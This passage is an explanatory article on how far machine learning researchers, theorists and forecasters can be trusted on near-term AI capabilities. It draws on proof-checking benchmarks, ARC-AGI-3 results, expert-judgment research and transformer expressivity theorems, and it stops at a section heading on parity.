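# Machine learning researchers and theorists as experts on near-term AI capabilities

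## What is being asked, and who claims to know?

Journalists, governments and companies that want to know what artificial intelligence can do often consult two kinds of academic. Machine learning researchers study AI systems mainly by training and testing them. Theorists study them mainly by proof, using theoretical computer science and learning theory (the mathematics of what a program can infer from data). People ask both groups much the same question: what can these systems do now, and what will they do over the next five years or so? That period is short enough for someone to check the answer. The question is about *capabilities*, which are tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate under stated conditions, such as the tools it has, the time it gets and the number of attempts. In conversation people usually leave out the rate and the conditions, which causes many of the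 disagreements.

Take one case. Will a language model, a program of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, reliably check a long mathematical proof next year?

Mathematicians have practical reasons to ask. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Newer proofs are far longer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It takes up roughly 17 million lines of code, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

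Alpöge's code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs. A small, rigid program, which is not a language model, already checks Lean proofs step by step against the axioms of logic. Most mathematics, though, is in prose, and a Lean check covers only the Lean code. When OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, it included a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the code does not correspond to the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* recounts, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. A person or a machine still has to check the prose, which is hard because, as *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out, one wrong assertion in the middle can make the whole argument unsound while every later step is valid on its own terms,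 with no visible sign of the error.

Whether a language model will do that reading next year involves four questions. Can any system of this design do it in principle? Does a present system do it? Will one do it by a given date? Will it work in ordinary use? Someone can answer yes to one and no to another without contradiction.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between capability, deployment and effects on society. They trace much of the apparent disagreement about AI timelines to people having different targets in mind. In one large survey of AI researchers, for example, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people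 with similar training, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on definitions.

### Can any system of this design do it in principle?

Nearly all current language models are based on the *transformer*, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During *training*, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a procedure measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. This repeats over an enormous collection of writing. Developers then usually train the model further, for example by rewarding answers that a checker can confirm.

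A trained model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the text so far goes once through a stack of layers, which is called a *forward pass*. In each layer, every position in the text draws information from earlier positions, a step called attention, and transforms it. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The number of layers is fixed, so each forward pass has as many successive steps for "is 7 odd?" as for "is this forty-page proof correct?"

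*Chain of thought* loosens that constraint. The model writes intermediate text before its answer, and each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so the number of successive steps grows with the length of the text. A theorem about the limits of a single forward pass therefore need not apply to a model that can write ten pages of working before it judges a proof "valid" or "invalid", even if it applies to one that must answer straight after the proof's last line.

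"In principle" is also ambiguous. It could refer to *expressivity*, which is whether some setting of the weights would make a transformer a perfect proof checker. Even if such a setting exists, training on a finite amount of data might never find it, which is a question of *learnability*.

### Does a present system do it?

Researchers here usually use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks on which they score systems. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built one for proof checking. They collected 888 proofs that language models had written for problems at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Experts with doctoral-level training judged whether each proof was valid and marked the fatal step in each invalid one. The models under test then had to judge each proof and explain their verdict.

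DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, with a headline score of 65.1. It got 78.1% of the valid proofs and 55.8% of the flawed ones right, with credit only where its explanation agreed with the experts'. The headline score is the harmonic mean of those two rates, which stays low if either rate is low. Claude Opus 4.8's results were much more lopsided. On verdicts alone, it accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the flawed ones.

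The models would probably do better on average proofs than on these, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which an AI checker had given inconsistent verdicts and discarded the easy ones. Results also depend on the checking procedure. The team trained its own checker on expert annotations, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted the proof only if every run did. On a separate test set, that system scored 82.1 when only verdicts were counted, well ahead of GPT-5.5.

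"Reliably" is a separate requirement. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares six models on competition-level proofs that humans had graded. The smaller open models came within about 10% of the leading ones in accuracy but were up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly, and every model's accuracy changed with the wording of the prompt. "Long" is also a requirement, and exam proofs are short compared with research papers. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that current models frequently falter on research-level proofs.

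Taken together, the three studies show that the answer is "not reliably" for the models of spring and early summer 2026. They don't cover GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI has since released in that order. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

### Will one do it by a given date?

A prediction must be specific enough for somebody to mark it right or wrong later. An example is that by 31 December 2027, a publicly available model will accept at least 90% of the valid proofs in Kong and colleagues' benchmark and reject at least 90% of the flawed ones. Both conditions are needed because a model could meet the second by rejecting every proof. A *probability forecast* assigns a probability, such as 70%, to a claim like this.

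A single outcome reveals little about a forecaster, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Over many forecasts, one can check her *calibration*, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she gave a 70% chance will happen.

The *Brier score* summarizes a forecaster's record in one number. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a 90% forecast, the squared difference is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A perfect score is zero, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

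Squaring the errors penalizes confident misses heavily. Suppose that eight events out of ten come true. A forecaster who said 80% each time scores 0.16. One who said 90% each time scores (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.17, and one who said 99% scores about 0.196. Calibration alone is not enough for a good score, though. A forecaster who knows only that six in ten events of some type happen, and says 60% every time, is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. To score well, she has to give high probabilities to the events that will happen and low probabilities to the others.

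All of this requires forecasts whose dates have passed. Sarma and colleagues say the shortage of such forecasts is one of the main weaknesses of forecasting about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level.

### Will it work in ordinary use?

Mathematicians already use language models to look for errors. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes running a few dozen published papers in his own areas through AI. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and he checked and confirmed all five himself. One was in a 2023 paper of his own, which contained a calculation he had doubted for some time.

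Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now put their drafts through a model before posting them. He and four co-authors had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of 656 arXiv preprints dated January 2025 to July 2026 and search for counterexamples. The model reported major errors in about 6% of the papers. For 137 papers from August and September 2026, the rate fell to 1.5%, which is two papers instead of the about eight expected at the earlier rate.

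Gehrunger thinks it likely that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed the errors it found. He says the reason may also be that recent papers are partly AI-written, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-written argument. The drop in the rate is consistent with both explanations, so we can't tell from it whether the checking works or the checker is missing more errors as AI-written papers become more common.

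Good results in practice are compatible with the poor benchmark scores because the two measure different things. Castillo-Ramirez's five out of five shows that the flags were sound, but not how many errors the AI missed, and missing errors was the main failing that Kong and colleagues found. How much those misses matter depends on who is using the tool. An author who verifies every flag is no worse off than before when the model misses an error, but a journal that replaced its referees with the same model would print the errors it missed.

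### The candidates

Five groups claim some authority here.

*Academic machine learning researchers* run tests like the one on the 888 proofs and publish their methods along with the scores. To study the leading commercial models, they mostly depend on the versions companies choose to sell. *Theorists* prove what a given design can or cannot compute, or how much data it needs to learn something. Their results hold whenever their assumptions are met.

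*Laboratory staff*, the employees of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, see models and results before anyone else. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI said in October 2026 that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, another famous open question, and withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Almost nobody except people inside the company could judge what the proof implied about the model. Laboratory staff also have a commercial interest in what the public believes.

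*Specialists in the task's own field* are, in this example, mathematicians. They know which gaps invalidate a proof and which a competent reader can easily fill in. Such people are usually called domain experts, but who counts as one depends on the subject. In a forecasting tournament on AI questions, the domain experts are AI specialists. *Superforecasters* are generalists who earned the name through accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most have no technical knowledge of AI, but they have a record of assigning sensible probabilities to unfamiliar questions. Some tournaments have compared them directly with AI specialists.

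Many people belong to more than one group. Boaz Barak, a Harvard theorist known for work on computational complexity and cryptography, joined OpenAI in 2024. Sébastien Bubeck, known for theorems on optimisation and online learning, moved there from Microsoft the same year. Alpöge is a mathematician who works at Anthropic. Their predictions may rest on a theorem, an unreleased model or a hunch, and readers can't tell which from a job title.

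### How quickly a "cannot" expires

A claim about what present AI systems can do needs a date, whoever makes it. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games on a coloured grid. The player is told neither the rules nor the goal and must work out both by playing. The score for each level is the square of the ratio of a good human player's moves to the AI's, so an AI that needs 100 moves where the human needed 10 earns 1%. Human testers with no preparation solved every game. The best AI model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A fair reading of that result at the time was that AI could not learn an unfamiliar game.

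ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it retains between requests. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

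The choice of harness had already caused trouble in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed a threefold gain for the older GPT-5.6 Sol to the same two features. After Astra's launch, many outlets compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the mistake. The March runs are closer to the Standard harness than to the other one. ARC Prize described them as using no harness, but the instructions carried each of the model's replies over to its next turn. Most of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% therefore seems to come from a change in the models.

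ARC Prize, which designed the test, also had to revise its pre-launch expectation that an AI would need many more moves than a person, even in games the AI solved. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still does not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, which the world outside them mostly lacks.

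## When does expertise make someone good at prediction?

ARC Prize designed every game in ARC-AGI-3 and still misjudged how efficiently an AI would play them. Knowing a subject well and predicting what will happen in it are different skills. Psychologists have spent decades working out when experts also predict well.

### Regularity and feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman became known for showing how often professional judgment goes wrong, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied fire commanders and others whose snap judgments were remarkably good. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) treats skilled intuition as a form of recognition. A nurse who senses that a newborn in intensive care is developing an infection, before a blood test shows it, has seen the same signs in earlier babies, even if she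 can't list them.

This kind of recognition develops only in a regular environment, where there are stable links between the signs a person could notice and what happens next. The person also needs long practice, with quick and unambiguous feedback, to learn those links. An environment can be regular even if outcomes are uncertain. Poker players lose plenty of good bets, but good bets pay off more often than bad ones, so players can learn to spot them.

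Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, so he was spreading the disease he predicted.

Confidence is not a guide to accuracy either. While serving in the Israeli army's psychological research unit, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

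Expertise is also uneven within a field. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated* expertise, and they think it is the rule. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will succeed commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced. Professionals and the people who consult them both have trouble telling where the skill stops.

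Psychologists who studied clinical psychologists tended to conclude that experts were poor judges, while those who studied physicists concluded the opposite. In *Competence in experts* (1992), James Shanteau attributed the difference to the kinds of task each group had chosen to study. He listed livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists and mathematicians as skilled, and stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, admissions officers and intelligence analysts as poor performers. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists because they do some parts of their work much better than others.

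The experts Shanteau studied did well when their subject didn't change while they judged it, when similar problems recurred, and when they could break a problem into parts and learn the right answer afterwards. They did badly on one-off problems, subjects that kept changing, and human behaviour.

A machine learning researcher who changes a training recipe often learns within days whether the change helped. She does this repeatedly, so her hunches about which change to try next deserve respect. She has had no such practice at predicting what AI will do in 2028. She has probably made few forecasts of that kind and written down fewer, and she learns the results years later, when so much else has changed that she can easily explain away a miss. Her daily feedback can even mislead her about the future. If a model fails at a task she gives it, she correctly learns that the model can't do it under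 those conditions, but that lesson can be out of date within months, as happened with ARC-AGI-3.

A theorist gets decisive feedback on whether a proof is valid, because a colleague, a referee or Lean can find a gap in it. She gets far less feedback on whether her assumptions fit the systems that companies deploy. For example, a referee can confirm a theorem about a transformer that must answer after one forward pass without asking whether anybody still uses models that way. The theorem stays true even if nobody does, so she may go years without learning that it no longer applies to the products people ask her about.

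Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but researchers can also forecast by other means. Someone who fits a curve to past benchmark scores and extrapolates to next year does not need trained intuition, though she still needs the world to be regular enough for the trend to continue.

### Specialists against simple rules

Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, tested how well specialists could predict developments in their own subject. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers forecasts he collected over almost 20 years from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing its position at the next election, keeping it or strengthening it. Participants rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. The total number of predictions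 is given as about 28,000 in Cato Unbound and 82,361 in other accounts, apparently because the latter count each of the three ratings separately.

Tetlock compared the experts with simple rules that require no expertise. One gave every outcome the same chance, and another predicted that whatever had been happening would continue. The average expert did slightly better than the first rule and slightly worse than the second.

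Kahneman and Klein say the experts did poorly because large-scale history is too complex to forecast over long periods, so experience can't help, and that they were no better than untrained newspaper readers. A review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, is milder, concluding that experts are bad but other people are worse. Tetlock's results are compatible with both views. Specialists did about as well as experts from other fields who answered the same questions, but both groups beat a sample of undergraduates. A modest amount of knowledge improved forecasts, but more didn't improve them further.

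Tetlock's averages also combine two types of expert. Those he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily, forecast better than those he called hedgehogs, who explained most events through one big idea. The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing would have. There are hedgehogs in AI too. Some are certain that more computing power will bring every capability, and others that a program trained to predict text can never reason. People who run experiments and people who prove theorems can be either type.

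Politics is hard to predict, and AI may be a fairer test of expertise because benchmark scores sometimes rise along fairly smooth curves. But when progress is regular enough for a specialist to foresee, a non-specialist can often predict it too by extending the trend line. The specialist adds something only when she knows why the trend is about to change. Simple rules have also done well in other fields. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between professionals' judgments and mechanical formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, tied in 65 and did worse in 8. Much of their advantage came from consistency, since people don't always give the same answer to the same case.

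How accurate people's forecasts are depends heavily on how far ahead they look. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that on questions about five years ahead, hardly anyone does appreciably better than chance, and those who do still don't beat simple extrapolation. Over shorter periods, some people do much better. In forecasting tournaments, superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days before an event as ordinary participants were 80 days before. If AI resembles the subjects of those tournaments, a forecast for next year deserves much more attention than one for 2031 from the same person.

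### Doing the work and talking about it

Sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory* expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from *interactional* expertise, the ability to discuss that work with practitioners on their own terms. Collins himself gained interactional expertise by spending decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. He learned to discuss their detectors fluently without being able to build one.

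A theorist who reads the experimental papers and attends the same conferences can likewise talk well about training large models without having trained one. Many academic machine learning researchers are in that position with the largest commercial models, which few people outside the companies have worked on. A journalist who interviews them can't tell them apart from people who have trained these models, because people with interactional expertise are good at conversation about the work.

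The philosopher Alvin Goldman draws a related distinction in *Experts* (2001) between a field's main questions, such as what a transformer can learn, and questions about the state of the debate, such as what evidence exists and which researchers believe what. Goldman calls someone who knows only the state of the debate an expert in a weak sense.

For forecasting, the weak sense of expertise may often be enough, since Tetlock's outsiders matched his specialists. Hands-on experience matters more for establishing what a system does today. The outlets that mistakenly compared ARC-AGI-3 scores from two different harnesses could follow the discussion about the test, but someone who had run models through both would have been much less likely to do so.

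### Choosing between two experts who disagree

Goldman's main concern is a layperson who has to choose between two rival experts and can't judge the subject herself. He lists five kinds of evidence that she could use:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each
- credentials, and what other experts think of each one's ability
- interests and biases
- past track records

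Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends a similar list to policy makers, in the form of questions.

Arguments and credentials give a layperson limited help in judging experts on AI. She can't check a proof about attention or tell whether a model saw the test questions during training. She can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as indirect evidence, but warns that a practised debater can look better informed than he is. A professorship shows that colleagues value someone's research, but they usually didn't check the accuracy of that person's forecasts before hiring them.

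*Agreement* is more useful, but a simple headcount can badly overstate it. Suppose that experts A and B both assert some claim. Goldman measures how strongly this supports the claim with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that they would both assert it if it were true, divided by the probability that they would both assert it if it were false. The ratio splits into two factors:

[P(A asserts it | true) ÷ P(A asserts it | false)] × [P(B asserts it | A does, true) ÷ P(B asserts it | A does, false)]

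Suppose A would assert a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Her assertion doubles the odds that the claim is true, which raises a listener's belief from 50% to 67%. If B is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, his assertion doubles the odds again, and belief rises to 80%. If B repeats whatever A says, his assertion adds no evidence and belief stays at 67%. The same is true if B repeats A only some of the time, as long as he is no more likely to do so when she is right than when she is wrong.

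Machine learning researchers read the same papers and use many of the same benchmarks, so a hundred of them who agree may amount to only a few independent opinions. A famous pioneer and the former students who repeat the pioneer's view count as roughly one opinion. Agreement is stronger evidence when people reached the same conclusion in different ways. If a theorist proves that a certain design can't carry out some computation, and an experimenter who has never seen the theorem finds that trained models fail at it, each has evidence that the other lacks.

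*Interests* are often easy for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Employees of AI companies have a stake in how capable people think their models are. Academics have smaller stakes. A researcher who builds a benchmark gains if it stays hard, and a theorist who proves a limit gains if the limit matters in practice. Both also compete for grants, and Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to protect its funding. Interests are a good reason to discount an expert's claim, but they don't settle who is right when both experts have them.

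Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, and they suit this subject well. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only someone with astronomical training can say today whether it will happen, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it does. A layperson can therefore check an expert's past answers without following the reasoning behind them. She can check a claim that a model will pass a named test by a named date in the same way, but not a casual remark in an interview that AI is "nowhere near" doing mathematics.

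A short track record is also weak evidence of skill. If a hundred people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about three of them will get all five right. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who get lucky in this way come to believe they are skilled, and their audiences may well believe it too.

### Predictions of human-level AI

There were hardly any track records to check for predictions of human-level AI, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for signs of skill in the predictions themselves. They started from a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave some indication of when AI would reach roughly human level. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single date, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

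The predicted dates varied widely, often differing by fifty years. The most common choice was 16 to 25 years after the prediction, which accounted for 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and that there seemed to be no such thing as an AI expert on this question.

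The comparison turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data has no column for whether someone is an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala apparently used records whether a prediction *relied* on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or a philosophical argument. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, ended up in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

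Armstrong then supplied new figures, with the predictions sorted by who made them. AI Impacts, the research group Katja Grace was writing for, has also published median dates from an edited version of the same data.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | Over 75 years away | Median date (predictions since 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
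| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

So the groups did differ, although Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". The difference doesn't make the specialists more accurate, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, and AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Experts also still disagree after the correction. About a quarter of the predictions by AI researchers outside AGI put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, and nearly as many put it more than 75 years away, so many of these predictions must be badly wrong.

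All of this evidence concerns distant dates for a loosely defined event, which is close to the worst case on Shanteau's list, so it is weak evidence of whether a researcher can predict next year's score on a benchmark. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from steady work, which people forecast fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea, which people don't. They used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the second kind, years before Alpöge announced his proof. Near-term AI forecasts involve both kinds, since companies can plan to buy more chips but can't schedule the discovery of a better training method.

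Armstrong and Sotala advise forecasters to make their task more like the tasks experts do well, by breaking the problem into parts and practising on related questions that provide feedback. This is much easier for near-term capabilities than for human-level AI. Before each major model release, a researcher could write down her probability that the model will pass each of ten named tests, and within weeks she could calculate her Brier score.

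## What can theorists prove about a language model's abilities?

Theorists usually publish proofs about language models and rarely publish probabilities. A typical proof shows either that some transformer of a certain type can solve a problem correctly for every input of every length, or that no such transformer can. These results bear on whether a language model could, in principle, check long proofs. Most of the results start from the fact that a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

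### The limits of a single forward pass

Theorists compare transformers with circuits to work out what a fixed number of layers can do. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which takes in bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1, so it can check whether most of them are. The *depth* of a circuit is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Its *size* is the number of gates.

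Each circuit handles inputs of one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every length n. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same as n grows and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists usually also require that a simple program can generate the circuit for each length. These circuits can do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

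Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such circuits can reproduce everything a transformer does in one forward pass. They assume that the number of layers is fixed, and that every number inside the transformer has at most c × log n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the input and c is a constant. Their proof builds the circuit piece by piece:

1. A number with c × log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible values. For an input of 1,000 tokens and c = 1, that is 10 bits and about 1,000 values. A lookup table can therefore replace any operation on one or two such numbers, and a circuit of depth 3 can implement the table.
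2. Attention adds up contributions from all n positions. A lookup table for that would be far too big, but threshold gates can add n numbers at constant depth.
3. The transformer processes all positions at the same time, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper.
4. Stacking the layers gives a total depth of 3 + (9 + 2a) × d, where d is the number of layers and a is the depth of the circuit that does the adding. The input length n does not appear in the formula.

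A single pass therefore can't reliably solve any problem outside TC⁰ once inputs are long enough. But it is hard to prove that a problem is outside TC⁰. One example is graph connectivity, the problem of deciding from a list of direct links between towns whether a traveller can get from A to B. The obvious method follows one link after another, so longer routes take more successive steps. A faster method joins stretches of route in parallel, doubling their length each round. It covers a route of 1,000 links in about ten rounds, but longer routes still need more rounds. Nobody has found a method of reasonable size that needs only a constant number of steps, and theorists widely believe that none exists.

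Theorists haven't proved that constant-depth circuits can't solve connectivity. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that nobody even knows whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length). If it did, constant-depth circuits could solve connectivity. Few theorists expect that, but the result about connectivity depends on a conjecture, while the result that circuits can simulate transformers does not.

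A transformer can check in a single pass whether the brackets match in a logical formula of any length, such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1), where 0 means false and 1 means true. But Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, explains that no transformer of this kind can correctly evaluate every such formula as true or false unless the complexity class TC⁰ equals NC¹, which most theorists believe is larger.

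All of these results depend on how many bits each number has. Early proofs allowed infinite precision, which lets a transformer carry out any computation, but Merrill and Sabharwal consider that assumption unrealistic. At the other extreme, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer whose numbers have a constant number of bits falls into a weaker class than TC⁰, one whose circuits can't take a majority vote. Between these extremes, Chiang showed that the TC⁰ limit still holds if the number of bits grows as any fixed power of n. The assumption of about log n bits is close to practice. For an input of 256,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 18, and real models commonly store numbers in 16 or 32 bits.

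Input length is a bigger obstacle to applying the theorem to a product. The limit applies only to "large enough" inputs, and the proof doesn't give a length at which a model with, say, 100 layers must start to fail. Merrill and Sabharwal say that practical transformers may easily solve these hard problems when the input is short. They also note that their setup excludes models that read their own earlier output, as chatbots normally do.

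### What written steps add

A model that writes intermediate text can use it as memory. Suppose the task is to say whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, which is called its *parity*. For the eight bits 10110101, a model can keep a running tally:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally so far | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even | even | odd |

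The last entry, "odd", is the answer, because there are five ones. To write each entry, the model needs only the previous entry and the next bit, and it flips the tally only if that bit is a 1. No single pass has to do more than that, and the same procedure works for 800 bits if the model writes 800 entries.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) calculated how much a transformer gains from different numbers of written steps. The table combines their results with others from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

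| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What some transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Imitate any machine that has a fixed amount of memory and reads the input once, as the running tally does |
| About n² | Decide whether one point in a network can be reached from another, even if the links are one-way |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
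| No limit | Anything that any computer can compute |

The last two rows depend on simulating a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Any algorithm can run on such a machine. The transformer has no tape, so it writes one token for each step the machine takes, recording the machine's internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the next symbol the machine reads, the transformer adds up all the past moves to get the current position. It then uses attention to find the last step at which the machine was in that position, and retrieves the symbol written there.

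This result also depends on an idealised attention that splits its weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. Real attention, called softmax, gives every position at least a little weight, and these small weights add up over a long text. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) identifies only one proof that a single fixed softmax transformer can simulate any Turing machine, and that simulation is exponentially slower than the machine. For example, if each extra step of the machine doubled the length of the simulation, a 30-step computation would take about a billion steps.

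Even with idealised attention, a polynomial number of steps can be impractical. If a problem takes n³ steps, an input of 1,000 tokens would need a billion tokens of working. Merrill and Sabharwal say that so many passes through a large model are probably not feasible.

Developers can also add successive steps without having the model write any text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before they produce a token. It cites a proof that, in the same number of rounds, they can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can do. A company can therefore avoid the single-pass limit by changing the model's design.

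### How many steps does a problem need?

Each step a model writes takes time and costs money, so companies would like their models to reach answers in fewer steps. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that for some problems the number of steps can't fall much. Their proof assumes hard attention, in which each attention head (one of several attention mechanisms working in parallel in a layer) takes information from exactly one position.

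Under that assumption, some tasks need no written steps. To check whether every bit in a string is 1, a single head can look for a 0 anywhere in the string. For parity, Amiri and colleagues show that the number of written steps has to grow at least in proportion to the number of bits, so the running tally is about as short as a solution can be. If a transformer used far fewer steps than there are bits, someone could fix the values of some of the bits so that every head attends only to those bits. The answer would then not depend on the remaining bits, but flipping any one of them changes the parity, so the transformer would give the wrong answer for some strings.

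They prove similar bounds for three other tasks. Multiplying two N-digit binary numbers takes steps at least proportional to N, and they give a method that takes about N × log N steps, far fewer than the roughly N² of the method taught in school. Finding the median of N numbers takes steps proportional to N. In a network with N points and M links, deciding whether one point can be reached from another takes at least about M × log N steps.

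These bounds don't depend on unproved conjectures, unlike the claim that connectivity is outside TC⁰. But they apply to the worst case and assume hard attention, which real models don't use. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic kind of transformer could learn to succeed with much shorter working. Their experiments with ordinary trained transformers suggest that the working for parity can't be shortened much. On strings of up to 500 bits, the models still succeeded when they wrote down only every second or third tally, but not when they skipped more.

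Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved in *Let Me Think!* that taking a majority vote over many short chains of thought can work far worse than using one long chain. In their task, a starting point in a network is connected to exactly one of two targets, and the model must determine which. If the usual conjecture about connectivity is true, one chain of polynomial length can solve every case, but a majority vote over any polynomial number of constant-length chains does barely better than a coin toss in the hardest cases. This is because a majority vote is itself a threshold gate, so adding one to a set of TC⁰ circuits produces another TC⁰ circuit.

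### Parity and the gap between expressing and learning

Everything so far concerns expressivity, which is whether suitable weights exist. Parity shows how little that can reveal about a trained model.

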